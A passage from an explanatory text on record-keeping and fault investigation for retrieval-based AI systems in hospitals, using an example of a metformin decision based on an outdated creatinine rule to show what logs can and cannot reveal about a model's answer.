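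Keeping everything creates a privacy risk, because prompts may contain medical records or bank statements. A hospital can store a document's identifier and a digital fingerprint of its text instead of another copy, but this works only if the archive still holds that version of the document. The record also needs its own access limits and deletion dates.

A complete record shows an investigator what the system retrieved and sent to the model, but not why the model answered as it did. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's metformin because the system applied the old creatinine rule. If the record shows that only the old label reached the prompt, the hospital has found a fault in its index or search. The old label probably caused the answer, but the model may also have learned the old rule in training. In that case, fixing the index or search might not be enough.

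If the record instead shows that the prompt contained the current label and the answer cited it, the search worked. The model may have answered from what it learned in training or misread the passage, and the log looks the same in both cases. Asking the model to explain its answer would only add more generated text to the record.

To investigate the cause, the hospital has to run the deletion and altered-label tests described earlier, repeating each several times to separate a real effect from random variation. These tests need the original model version, which the vendor may withdraw before anyone discovers the error. For high-stakes answers, the operator could run a few deletion tests when the system produces the answer and store the results with the rest of the record.
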